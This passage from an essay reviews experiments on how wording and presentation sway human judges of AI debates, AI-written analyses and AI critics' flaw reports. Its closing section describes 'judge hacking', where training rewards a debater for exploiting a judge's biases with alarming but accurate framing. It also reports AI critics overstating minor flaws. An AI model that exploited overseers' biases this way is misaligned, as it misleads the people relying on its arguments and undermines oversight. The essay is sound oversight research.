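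But the study can't show that the wording caused such changes, because Cheng and colleagues didn't give people two differently worded versions of the same analysis. The models' answers were also wrong in 35% of the trials. Participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right, so some of the harm probably came from bad advice rather than from how the model presented it. In 59% of the explanations that Cheng and colleagues could classify, participants deferred to the AI as an expert source, which they might have done whatever words it used.

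In a second part of the study, Cheng and colleagues tried to hold the information constant, using simulated decision-makers instead of people. They took the claims from one model's analyses, rewrote them in neutral language, and had each model present them in its own way. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 then read the results, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common biases, including framing effects. Their decisions differed on about 1% of questions when GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the analysis, and on 9% to 16% when one of the three smallest models had.

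A simulated reader instructed to be biased can show where a text leaves room for bias, but not how often a clinician would make a mistake. The two sets of instructions may also have failed to isolate the effect of wording. The reader instructed to be rational answered 94% of questions correctly from Gemini's presentations and only 75% from those of the weakest model. A rational reader should do equally well with presentations that contain the same information, so either some models lost part of the information or this reader was also sensitive to wording.

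### One claim in six wordings

A smaller experiment did vary the wording for human readers. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built FrameRef, a collection of claims that an AI model rewrote in five styles, appealing to authority, general agreement, emotion, prestige or sensation. To check that the styles affected people, they took 40 claims, half of them true, and asked 120 people to judge the accuracy of 20 each. No one saw the same claim in two styles.

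The style affected how often people accepted false claims. Chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in 26. For true claims, the differences were smaller, and chance would produce them about one time in four. People who said they knew a topic well were more confident and worse at rejecting false claims about it.

De Lima and colleagues tested true and false claims separately and didn't report a test of whether the effect of wording differed between them, so their results don't show that wording matters only for false claims. Their tests also appear to treat all 2,400 answers as independent, although each person gave 20, which makes the result for false claims less certain than it looks.

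Rewording sometimes changed a claim's content. One original claim was that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, but the emotional version mentioned only Texas. Adding "It is widely acknowledged that" to a false claim also adds a second assertion, which is often false as well. The true claims are therefore a better guide to how wording affects judgments of an honest argument, and the experiment found no reliable effect for them. But it tested only judgments of accuracy. A judge who already accepts that the screening model misses 12 patients in 10,000 has to decide how much that matters.

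### How near the experiments come

In the best tests of purely true statements, researchers wrote the statements themselves. The land buyer's line about residential property and the incomplete descriptions that swayed people's choices in DeKay's survey were both designed to be true. These experiments show that true statements can mislead people who lack the rest of the facts.

Among studies in which an AI model writes the argument, the third experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its participants were people, and they changed their minds after reading mostly accurate claims, though some were false. The experiment asked whether a theory was true, not how much an agreed fact should count, and participants had no complete set of facts to compare with the model's selection. JANUS provides such a set and poses decisions that require weighing the facts, but nobody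 made those decisions.

Researchers could combine the two designs by taking pairs of JANUS summaries, discarding any with unsupported additions such as the one about premiums, and asking people to make the decision after reading one summary from each pair. Half the readers would also see the original six facts. If the choice of summary changed decisions only among readers without the facts, giving judges the full record would be a good defence. If it also changed decisions among readers who had the facts, missing information couldn't be the reason.

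## What happened when people judged AI debates?

The people misled in the land negotiation and the conspiracy conversations heard only one side. Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether presentation still sways judges who hear both sides.

The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits, involving a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had found most suspicious. Each side gave an opening account of the case, then an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not add to them. The judges hadn't read the stories, so they relied on the debaters for the facts.

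### One side rewritten

Liu and colleagues had an AI model write a plain debate for each of four stories and then rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. The rewritten case repeatedly returned to an early point, relied on faulty reasoning, put ordinary facts into technical language, or ran longer by adding a reason. Two versions of each rewrite for each side of each story made 64 rewritten debates, alongside the four plain ones. The opening accounts and the other side's text stayed the same.

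Each participant judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges after removing people who read too fast or failed a check on the story. The rewritten side won 174 of its 297 debates (59%), compared with about half expected if the rewriting had made no difference. They estimate the shift towards the rewritten side at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They had registered their prediction of this shift in advance. If the rewriting had no effect, evidence this strong for the prediction would appear in about two of every thousand experiments.

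| Whose case was the rewritten one | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker's | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker's | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two rows, so rewriting the second speaker's case instead of the first speaker's changed about 17 verdicts in every 100. Compared with the plain debates, rewriting helped only the second speaker. The first speaker did slightly worse, which may be chance because only 72 people judged plain debates. Still, the result leaves some doubt about whether both speakers can benefit.

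The estimated shifts for the separate techniques were 7.1 points for faulty reasoning, 7.2 for technical language, 9.2 for returning to an early point and 11.1 for extra length. Each estimate is based on about 75 judges, and none was statistically significant alone. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the four techniques together shift rulings, but it doesn't show which of them work.

### Who noticed

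After the judges ruled, Liu and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed any bias, meaning features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. Of the judges who read a rewritten debate, 55% said they had, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the rewritten side as more biased, and 11% identified the technique.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the rewritten side ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges who read a rewritten debate. Noticing the technique may have led them to discount the argument. But they were asked about it after ruling, and having just ruled against a side gave them a reason to call it biased. They were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% answering correctly compared with 51% of the others. That would make sense if they marked down the rewritten side whether or not it was telling the truth.

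Judges who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate sided with the rewritten case as often as judges who weren't. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the rewritten case.

Most judges also explained their rulings, and few mentioned presentation. In the necklace story, the thief's heels had left marks in a carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One judge read a longer case against the colonel and found it more persuasive, saying that the pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks did. This sounds like an ordinary judgment about two agreed facts, and nothing in it suggests that the length of the case mattered. We can't tell whether it did, because this judge might have said the same after reading the plain version.

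Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But they cited such evidence mostly in the two stories that judges found easiest, and in one of those, judges who cited it were no more accurate. They also sided with the rewritten case 69% of the time, so attention to physical evidence didn't seem to protect them from the techniques.

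### A filter, a fixed reply and an extra reason

Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI models before using it. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated another. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates that had already swayed at least one model, and a typical first attempt might have a smaller effect. But a capable debater could also try several versions on a model of its judge before choosing one, so the filter is somewhat realistic.

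The most important limit for the theory of debate is that the opponent couldn't respond to the rewriting. Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches unchanged to isolate the effect of the techniques. The opponent answered the original accusation but couldn't point out that an argument was circular or that a technical term added nothing, which is what advocates of debate count on it to do. The experiment suggests that a reply to the substance doesn't fully cancel the effect of presentation, but a reply aimed at the presentation might. No judges read the rewritten case by itself, so we also don't know how much the existing reply helped.

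Some of the techniques also change more than presentation. A fallacy is bad reasoning even when every fact in it is true, and a rule requiring sound arguments would forbid it. The longer cases contained a second reason with supporting facts, and the opponent had written its reply without seeing that reason. A judge who gave it some weight may have been responding sensibly to unanswered evidence. Using technical language and returning to an early point are closer to the changes in wording and emphasis that matter for a ruling on importance, but the interval for each includes zero.

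The judges had to settle a question of fact, as in most of the mock trials. The task partly resembles a ruling on importance, because neither debater could deny the story's facts and both had to argue about what those facts showed. But each story has a correct answer and some clue that points to it. A judge deciding whether four more missed illnesses per 10,000 should block a screening model has no such clue, so presentation might have more influence. Presentation might instead have less influence, because people may have firmer views about missed illnesses than about a fictional colonel.

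Finally, the study used only four stories, and the 95% interval accounts for how the results might differ with other judges but not with other stories.

### The first speaker or the easier story

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. In most of the mock trials in the earlier experiments, whatever came last had the advantage instead.

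Liu and colleagues interpret their result as an effect of order, but the same side always spoke first in each story. The true accusation came first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and second in the stories about the briefcase and the trophy. Among the judges who explained their rulings, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair, and 29% and 51% in the second. Accuracy may have been higher in the first pair because those stories produced easier debates.

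Votes on the mystery website provide a partial check on whether some stories were harder than others. Of the readers who voted on the real culprit, 82% said guilty in the quarterback story and 58% in the necklace story, compared with 66% for the briefcase and 88% for the trophy. So the briefcase and trophy stories don't look harder when read in full. But the debate judges saw only the facts that the debaters presented, and one side's choice of facts may have made a fairly easy story difficult. Swapping the speaking order within each story would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because Liu and colleagues rewrote each side of every story equally often.

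### Debates that corrected people

Across all the debates in Liu and colleagues' experiment, about 52% of judges found the culprit, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Other experiments have had more encouraging results.

In the earliest experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories they couldn't read in full. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a story hidden from the judges, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and their non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant, which made them less accurate because the consultant was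 wrong half the time.

In those experiments the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, so a debate gave the judge new facts. Two later studies tested whether debate can also change the minds of people who already hold a view.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The main results, excluding the experiments with panels of judges, were as follows.

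| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The consultant corrected mistaken judges about as often as the debate did, but it misled judges who had been right more often, 44% of the time compared with 11% for the debate. Having an opponent seems to have helped most by protecting judges from persuasive wrong answers.

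The debate group started ten points lower, so part of its improvement could have come from people guessing again after an unlucky first guess. But then judges who were right at first would have switched at about the same rate as those who were wrong, and they didn't. The size of debate's advantage over consultancy is less clear, because chance could explain the difference in final accuracy between groups of this size.

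The study also divided participants by whether their general belief about the subject was correct. One mistaken belief was that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among the 45 people in the debate group with a mistaken general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. Among the 47 with a correct one, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Debate apparently helped the people who were most often wrong, though most of them still answered incorrectly afterwards.

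A further 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the question they had answered beforehand. The result was not clearly better than chance, so it does not clearly show that people had learned something general.

Confidence predicted accuracy better here than in the detective stories. Among these judges and others who had read a debate but not yet discussed it, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. AI models were less consistent as judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

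Rahman and colleagues chose Covid-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

| Judges' general view | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
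|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The reported advantages of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics are differences between debate and consultancy at the end, and the smaller one could be chance. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a sceptic was not necessarily wrong about a particular claim. Only 68 judges completed the 896 sessions, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each session had a different judge.

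Here too, debate's main advantage was that it misled fewer people. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by their initial confidence. Among the most confident, 13% of those who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Of those who started with a wrong answer, 33% switched to the right one after a debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time.

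This advantage depends partly on comparing debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time. An adviser that was usually right would mislead fewer people, so an opponent would have fewer mistakes to prevent.

Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models classify how the debaters tried to persuade people. In about two-thirds of the debates, the debaters used conflicting evidence. They rarely told stories, encouraged empathy or tried to build rapport. These debates therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a debater relied on a moving case or a number chosen to alarm.

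### Research that supported a wrong answer

In many real uses, a judge will already know the AI system's answer and have some reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in that position. They told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that it was right 75% of the time.

In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. All could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, a sort of one-round debate. That half got 73% of their final answers right and the others got 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs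 another test.

The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They gave a probability before seeing the answer, another after reading it and a third after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This still happened in a later group who could each earn $15 for every correct answer.

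Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but it did not improve their accuracy. Both halves ended with about 73% or 74% of their answers right. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored about the same, although two of those ten did better than all 106 people in the main study.

Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have become more confident in the whole answer each time they confirmed one of its claims. An explanation for a wrong answer can contain many true claims, as the accurate arguments for conspiracy theories did, so checking them one at a time may make the answer look better. But GPT-4 may also have failed on questions where online sources are confusing or misleading. In that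 case, research could have raised confidence in the wrong answer even among people who did not already lean towards it.

The second study is evidence against relying on source-checking alone, but not against debate, because nobody in it heard an opponent. It also raises a problem for debates in which the judge can guess which answer the AI system really favours, since a judge who trusts the system may favour that answer before reading any arguments. In the published version of the paper (2026), Recchia and colleagues caution that their failure to find a benefit applies to the simple methods they tested and is only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

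### Better on average, but still movable

Debate can make people more accurate and still leave them open to manipulation, because presentation, such as speaking order, can change individual rulings without changing average accuracy.

Suppose judges are right 50% of the time without help and 65% of the time after a plain debate. Suppose also that skilful presentation gains nine percentage points for whichever side uses it, about the shift that Liu and colleagues found. Judges are then right 74% of the time when the correct side uses it and 56% when the wrong side does. If each side uses it equally often, the average is still 65%. An experimenter who looked only at the average would see that debate helped by 15 points but would miss the effect of presentation, even though 18 verdicts in 100 would depend on which side used it.

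Liu and colleagues' data follow this pattern, except that their debates didn't raise accuracy. Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the rewritten debates. But the rewritten side won 59% of the time, which implies that judges were right in about 60% of the debates where the rewritten side was telling the truth and 43% of those where it wasn't.

In the invented example, debate remains useful even if the false side always has the better presentation, because 56% is still above 50%. With a smaller initial benefit, such as the seven points in Rahman and colleagues' study, the same disadvantage would leave judges slightly less accurate than before. These figures come from different tasks and judges, so the subtraction isn't a forecast, but it shows why a gain in average accuracy doesn't establish whether a debate is safe from manipulation.

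If two equally capable AI systems debated, both would probably present their cases as skilfully as they could. Liu and colleagues never rewrote both sides of the same debate, so their experiment doesn't show whether the effects of rewriting would cancel out. They might if both answers were equally easy to present well. But if the wrong answer has the more memorable example or the more alarming number, two equally skilful debaters could still leave the judge with a distorted view.

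Rulings on importance usually have no known correct answer, so researchers can't calculate their average accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* left out subjective questions for this reason. Researchers can only rewrite one side of the debate, keep the facts fixed, and count how many rulings change.

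## How do people weigh the flaws an AI critic reports?

A debate judge picks one of two answers, but a person reading a critic's report has to rank a list. Suppose a critic examines the hospital's screening model and reports twenty flaws, all of them real. The model misses four more patients per 10,000 than the current system. It also takes a minute to start, records dates in two formats and misspells a word in the letter to patients. The hospital can't fix everything before release, so somebody has to decide which flaws matter.

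The critic can influence that decision without reporting anything false. It could write that inconsistent dates "may compromise the integrity of patient records", which makes a small problem sound grave. It could also list the missed patients fourteenth, between two remarks about formatting. Nobody will object unless the hospital arranges for a second system to reply.

### More flaws and lower scores

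In Saunders and colleagues' experiment on summaries, raters who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also found more major and critical ones. The share of the model's summaries in which raters found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Some of that drop was probably warranted. Saunders and colleagues also asked people to write summaries with a hidden flaw, and raters found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The people who hid the flaws judged 71% of the raters' criticisms valid when the raters had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help apparently didn't lead raters to accept many more false criticisms.

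These checks show that most of the flaws were real, but they can't show that 0.7 points was the right penalty. Raters should lower the score a little when they learn of two more minor flaws. But after reading eight complaints, they might lower it further because of the sheer number, even though the model would write a complaint about a perfect summary if asked. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the flaws the same and change the number of complaints.

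Raters graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical. Saunders and colleagues intended each grade to be about twice as severe as the one below it, so a critical flaw counts for about eight minor ones. This scale makes it possible to add flaws up, but it doesn't establish that a summary with eight small omissions is as bad as one that gets the main event wrong.

McAleese and colleagues also saw critiques change ratings of answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had already called flawless. When their critic reported a problem in such an answer, contractors who read the critique said in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered their rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless. Reading the critique doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 24% covers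 only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

### Long lists and trivial flaws

A longer list of flaws is more likely to include the important one, but also more likely to include trivial or false ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors rated code critiques, and the longer critiques missed fewer severe problems but more often contained nitpicks and invented bugs.

The researchers could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, their system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

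predicted rating + *k* × number of passages criticised.

McAleese and colleagues got the predicted rating from the model they had trained on contractors' ratings. A larger *k* favours longer critiques. With four settings of *k*, the critic commented on an average of two, three, four or five passages. They used the setting that gave four for their main results, but they don't know which is best for people who use the critiques to rate answers. Collecting new ratings and training a new model for each setting, which they would have needed to do to find out, was too expensive.

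Contractors seemed willing to accept some nitpicks in exchange for reviews that caught more bugs. On code with naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the critic's reviews to those by human programmers 63% of the time, although the human reviews contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. When people edited the critic's reviews, the edited versions had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs and caught a similar number of real bugs. But the contractors recorded only whether a review contained *at least one* nitpick, so a review with one could get the same rating as a review with ten. These ratings therefore can't show how many trivial points it takes to make people overlook a serious one.

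The order of the list may matter as well. Saunders and colleagues sorted the criticisms by the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find each one helpful, and showed raters the estimates. A criticism can be helpful without being serious, and the researchers suspected that the estimates favoured nitpicks over severe flaws. In another test, they chose between answers according to how severe a flaw people confirmed in each. They chose better when a person rated eight criticisms and they used the most severe confirmed flaw than when the person rated only the criticism with the highest helpfulness estimate. A short list can leave out an important flaw if the criticisms are ranked by something other than importance.

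AI critics have improved a great deal since these studies. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each review the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with access to supplementary files, code and web search. The researchers split these reviews and the journals' own human reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers in or near their own fields.

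The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the correct ones as significant (it would help improve the paper), marginally significant (a typo, for example), or not significant (the reviewer should have left it out). They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significant, if correct | Marginally significant, if correct | Not significant, if correct |
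|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 94% | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| Worst human | 86% | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 83% | 66% | 28% | 7% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were significant. This could be because the models are better at judging importance, or because of their instructions. Kim and colleagues told the models to report only significant problems, at most five, with the most serious first. The human reviewers had no limit and made about nine criticisms per review, compared with four for the models. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the models, but a reviewer who reports only the five best points should find it easier to achieve a high percentage of significant criticisms.

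The scientists gave their top rating 570 times to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 260 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2. They gave one of the two lower ratings 496 times to the human reviewers' criticisms and 124 times to GPT-5.2's. An editor who wants to hear about every serious problem might prefer the human review, while an editor with little time might prefer the AI review.

About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms did not appear in any human review. Scientists rated 58% of the correct criticisms in this group as significant, compared with 64% of the correct ones that a human had also made. So the models found important flaws that the human reviewers had missed.

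AI reviews can get longer without getting more trivial. Kim and colleagues also built a reviewing system and raised its limit from 5 criticisms to 15. Running on GPT-5.4, it then averaged 7.4 criticisms per paper instead of 3.6, and it found 42% of the human reviewers' best criticisms instead of 27%. About 95% of its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, slightly more than before. The share was only about 60% for two other systems, which had no limit and averaged 11 and 19 criticisms per paper. An AI model rated the criticisms in this comparison, and Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the system that did best on it. Still, the result suggests that the trade-off McAleese and colleagues found depends partly on how well a critic can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one.

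### True flaws that sound too serious

In one example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", so it would also open files from a folder called "/safedir-old". The critic caught this real security hole. It also listed opening files only for reading as a problem that "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the task hadn't mentioned writing to files. The critique ended, "These issues must be addressed for a more secure and robust implementation."

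A reader who doesn't program couldn't tell that one of "these issues" was much worse than another. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the less serious ones.

Newer models do this too. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. In 54, the scientists objected that the AI reviewer had treated something normal in the field as a defect, and in 46 that its demands were too harsh, unrealistic or outside the paper's scope. The scientists usually accepted the facts. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper because outsiders couldn't reproduce its analysis from the details given. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep that material within the collaboration and aren't expected to publish it.

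The models in an ecology paper explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that such weak models couldn't support the paper's global projections, which included species losses of up to 89%. The scientist replied that the AI "does not understand how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive. Claude also pointed out that a study of brain disorders relied on data from healthy people. The scientist accepted this but said it wasn't constructive, because the authors couldn't do anything about it.

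The scientists' replies don't settle how serious these flaws are, because judging a flaw's importance includes deciding whether the field's customs excuse it. A result can be impressive by the standards of ecology and still be too weak to support a forecast for the whole planet. A limitation that nobody can fix may still be a good reason to doubt the conclusion. Specialists know what is normal in their field, which helps them recognise unreasonable demands, but they may have grown used to a real problem.

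Presentation may have affected the ratings in the other direction. Each AI criticism had a main point, quotations from the paper or other sources, and a comment on why each quotation mattered, while each human criticism was a single paragraph. One AI review included the sentence, "That omission is a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail." A scientist might rate such a criticism as significant because of its evidence, or because they had just read that it was significant. Kim and colleagues didn't show anybody the same criticism in both formats.

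Repetition could also make a flaw look more serious. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper and found that about 21% of pairs from different AI models made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from different human reviewers. A reader who finds the same flaw in three AI reports might count it as three independent opinions, although the models may share the same habits.

### How far experts agree

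A critic's exaggerations are harder to catch when experts disagree about how serious each flaw is. McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug, but less on whether it contained nitpicks or missed severe problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though they disagreed less when they had a description of a known bug to refer to.

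For 27 of the papers in Kim and colleagues' study, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Part of this gap arises because there were three possible ratings for significance and only two for correctness, and because the scientists rated most criticisms as correct. If they had given out the same mix of ratings at random, they would still have agreed about 80% of the time on correctness and 42% on significance.

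Cohen's kappa, a statistic that adjusts for this, puts agreement slightly higher on significance (0.31) than on correctness (0.28). Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which behaves better when nearly all the ratings are the same, and it gives 0.44 for significance and 0.82 for correctness. Importance was therefore the harder question to agree on by AC1, but not by kappa. Either way, two specialists gave different significance ratings to four in ten criticisms.

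Security experts have tried to use a formula to make such ratings more consistent. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. An evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether a user has to do something for the attack to work. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a program without logging in scores 9.8 (critical). The score drops to 8.8 (high) if the attack only works when a user opens a file or clicks a link.

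Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS to score the severity of software flaws. Their answers to its questions varied, though the answers aren't supposed to depend on who gives them. Evaluators disagreed about whether an attack requires action by a user, how the attacker reaches the program, and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component, even for some of the most widespread kinds of flaw. Accuracy depended more on the questions than on an evaluator's experience or knowledge of the official guidance.

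Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. The share of individual ratings that changed may be lower, because each person scored several flaws. If the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce it.

An earlier study by Holm and Afridi (2015) compared 384 participants' ratings with those in the main American database of software flaws, and 38% of the ratings fell into a different severity category from the database's. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of users called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Both opinions can be right, because a score that is often off by a point or two can still separate a trivial flaw from a disastrous one.

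Even if CVSS scores were perfectly consistent, a hospital couldn't use them alone to decide what to fix first. The organisation that maintains CVSS says it measures severity rather than risk and shouldn't be the only basis for ranking threats. Spring and colleagues have criticised it for ignoring harm to human life, which matters a great deal for flaws in medical devices.

Scoring also takes time. Users told Wunder and colleagues that an assessment takes about five minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 83 hours to score 1,000 flaws reported by an AI critic. A team with that many flaws to score will be tempted to adopt the critic's own severity ratings. If those ratings are wrong, the team wastes time on minor repairs or leaves serious flaws open for longer.

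The evaluators read the same descriptions and still reached different answers, so this kind of disagreement isn't a framing effect. A team could reduce much of it by averaging several people's scores, but averaging wouldn't help if the critic's wording pushed everyone's score in the same direction.

### The same flaw in two wordings

None of these studies gave people the same accurate report in two wordings and compared how severe they judged the flaw to be. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that research on AI oversight has mostly tested whether judges correctly accept or reject an answer. Much less of it has tested whether judges who reject an answer have found its real flaw. To help researchers test this, they published flawed answers to questions in medicine, mathematics and other subjects, with experts' notes on the errors. But they focused on errors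 bad enough to make the final answer wrong, so the collection is better suited to testing whether people can find a serious flaw than whether they can tell it from a trivial one.

The criticisms that Kim and colleagues collected would be a better starting point. Researchers could take some that two scientists had both called correct but only marginally significant, and write two versions of each with identical facts, one plain and one adding that the problem is "not a minor detail". Other scientists in the same field would each rate one version. If the added phrase raised the ratings, some of the AI models' apparent advantage in significance might come from how they write. Researchers could also take a criticism that both scientists had called significant and move it from the top of a list of fifteen to the bottom. If the move lowered its ratings, readers could miss a serious flaw even in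 a complete and accurate report.

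## Would training teach debaters to exploit presentation?

If the judge's rulings decide the reward, training makes whatever the winning debater wrote more likely next time. This reinforces sound arguments, but it also reinforces the use of an alarming figure that happened to sway the judge. A debater can therefore learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses without being asked to and without intending to deceive. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

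### How winning selects a wording

Suppose a model repeatedly argues against releasing systems like the hospital's screening model. It can accurately describe the flaw as "50% more missed cases" or as "12 missed per 10,000, compared with 8". Every judge has the full record, so the two descriptions are equally sound. Suppose also that the model wins 58.6% of its debates with "50% more" and 41.4% with the two rates. These win rates are hypothetical, since nobody has measured these wordings. They sit 8.6 points above and below an even split because Liu and colleagues found an average shift of that size when they rewrote one side of a debate.

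In a simple version of training, each round changes how often a wording is used in proportion to its win rate. The use of "50% more" relative to the wording that gives the two rates then grows by a factor of 58.6 / 41.4, or about 1.42, every round.

| Rounds of training | Share using "50% more", starting from 50% | Share using "50% more", starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 85% | 5% |
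| 10 | 97% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 91% |

Real training usually changes a model much less at each step, so the number of rounds means little. But a modest advantage adds up as long as judges keep making the same mistake.

Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, it is

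Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is its level in a particular output, and *ω* is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. In the example, *s* is 1 for "50% more" and 0 for the two rates. If the model starts by using each half the time, *ω* is 1.172 for "50% more" and 0.828 for the two rates. The covariance is 0.086, which takes the share from 50% to 58.6%.

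The equation has no term for the model's intentions, and it also applies to wording that accompanies success without causing it. If a model's best arguments happen to come in an alarmed tone, training will make the tone more common along with the arguments. But training can't reinforce wording that the model never produces.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included somebody's suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

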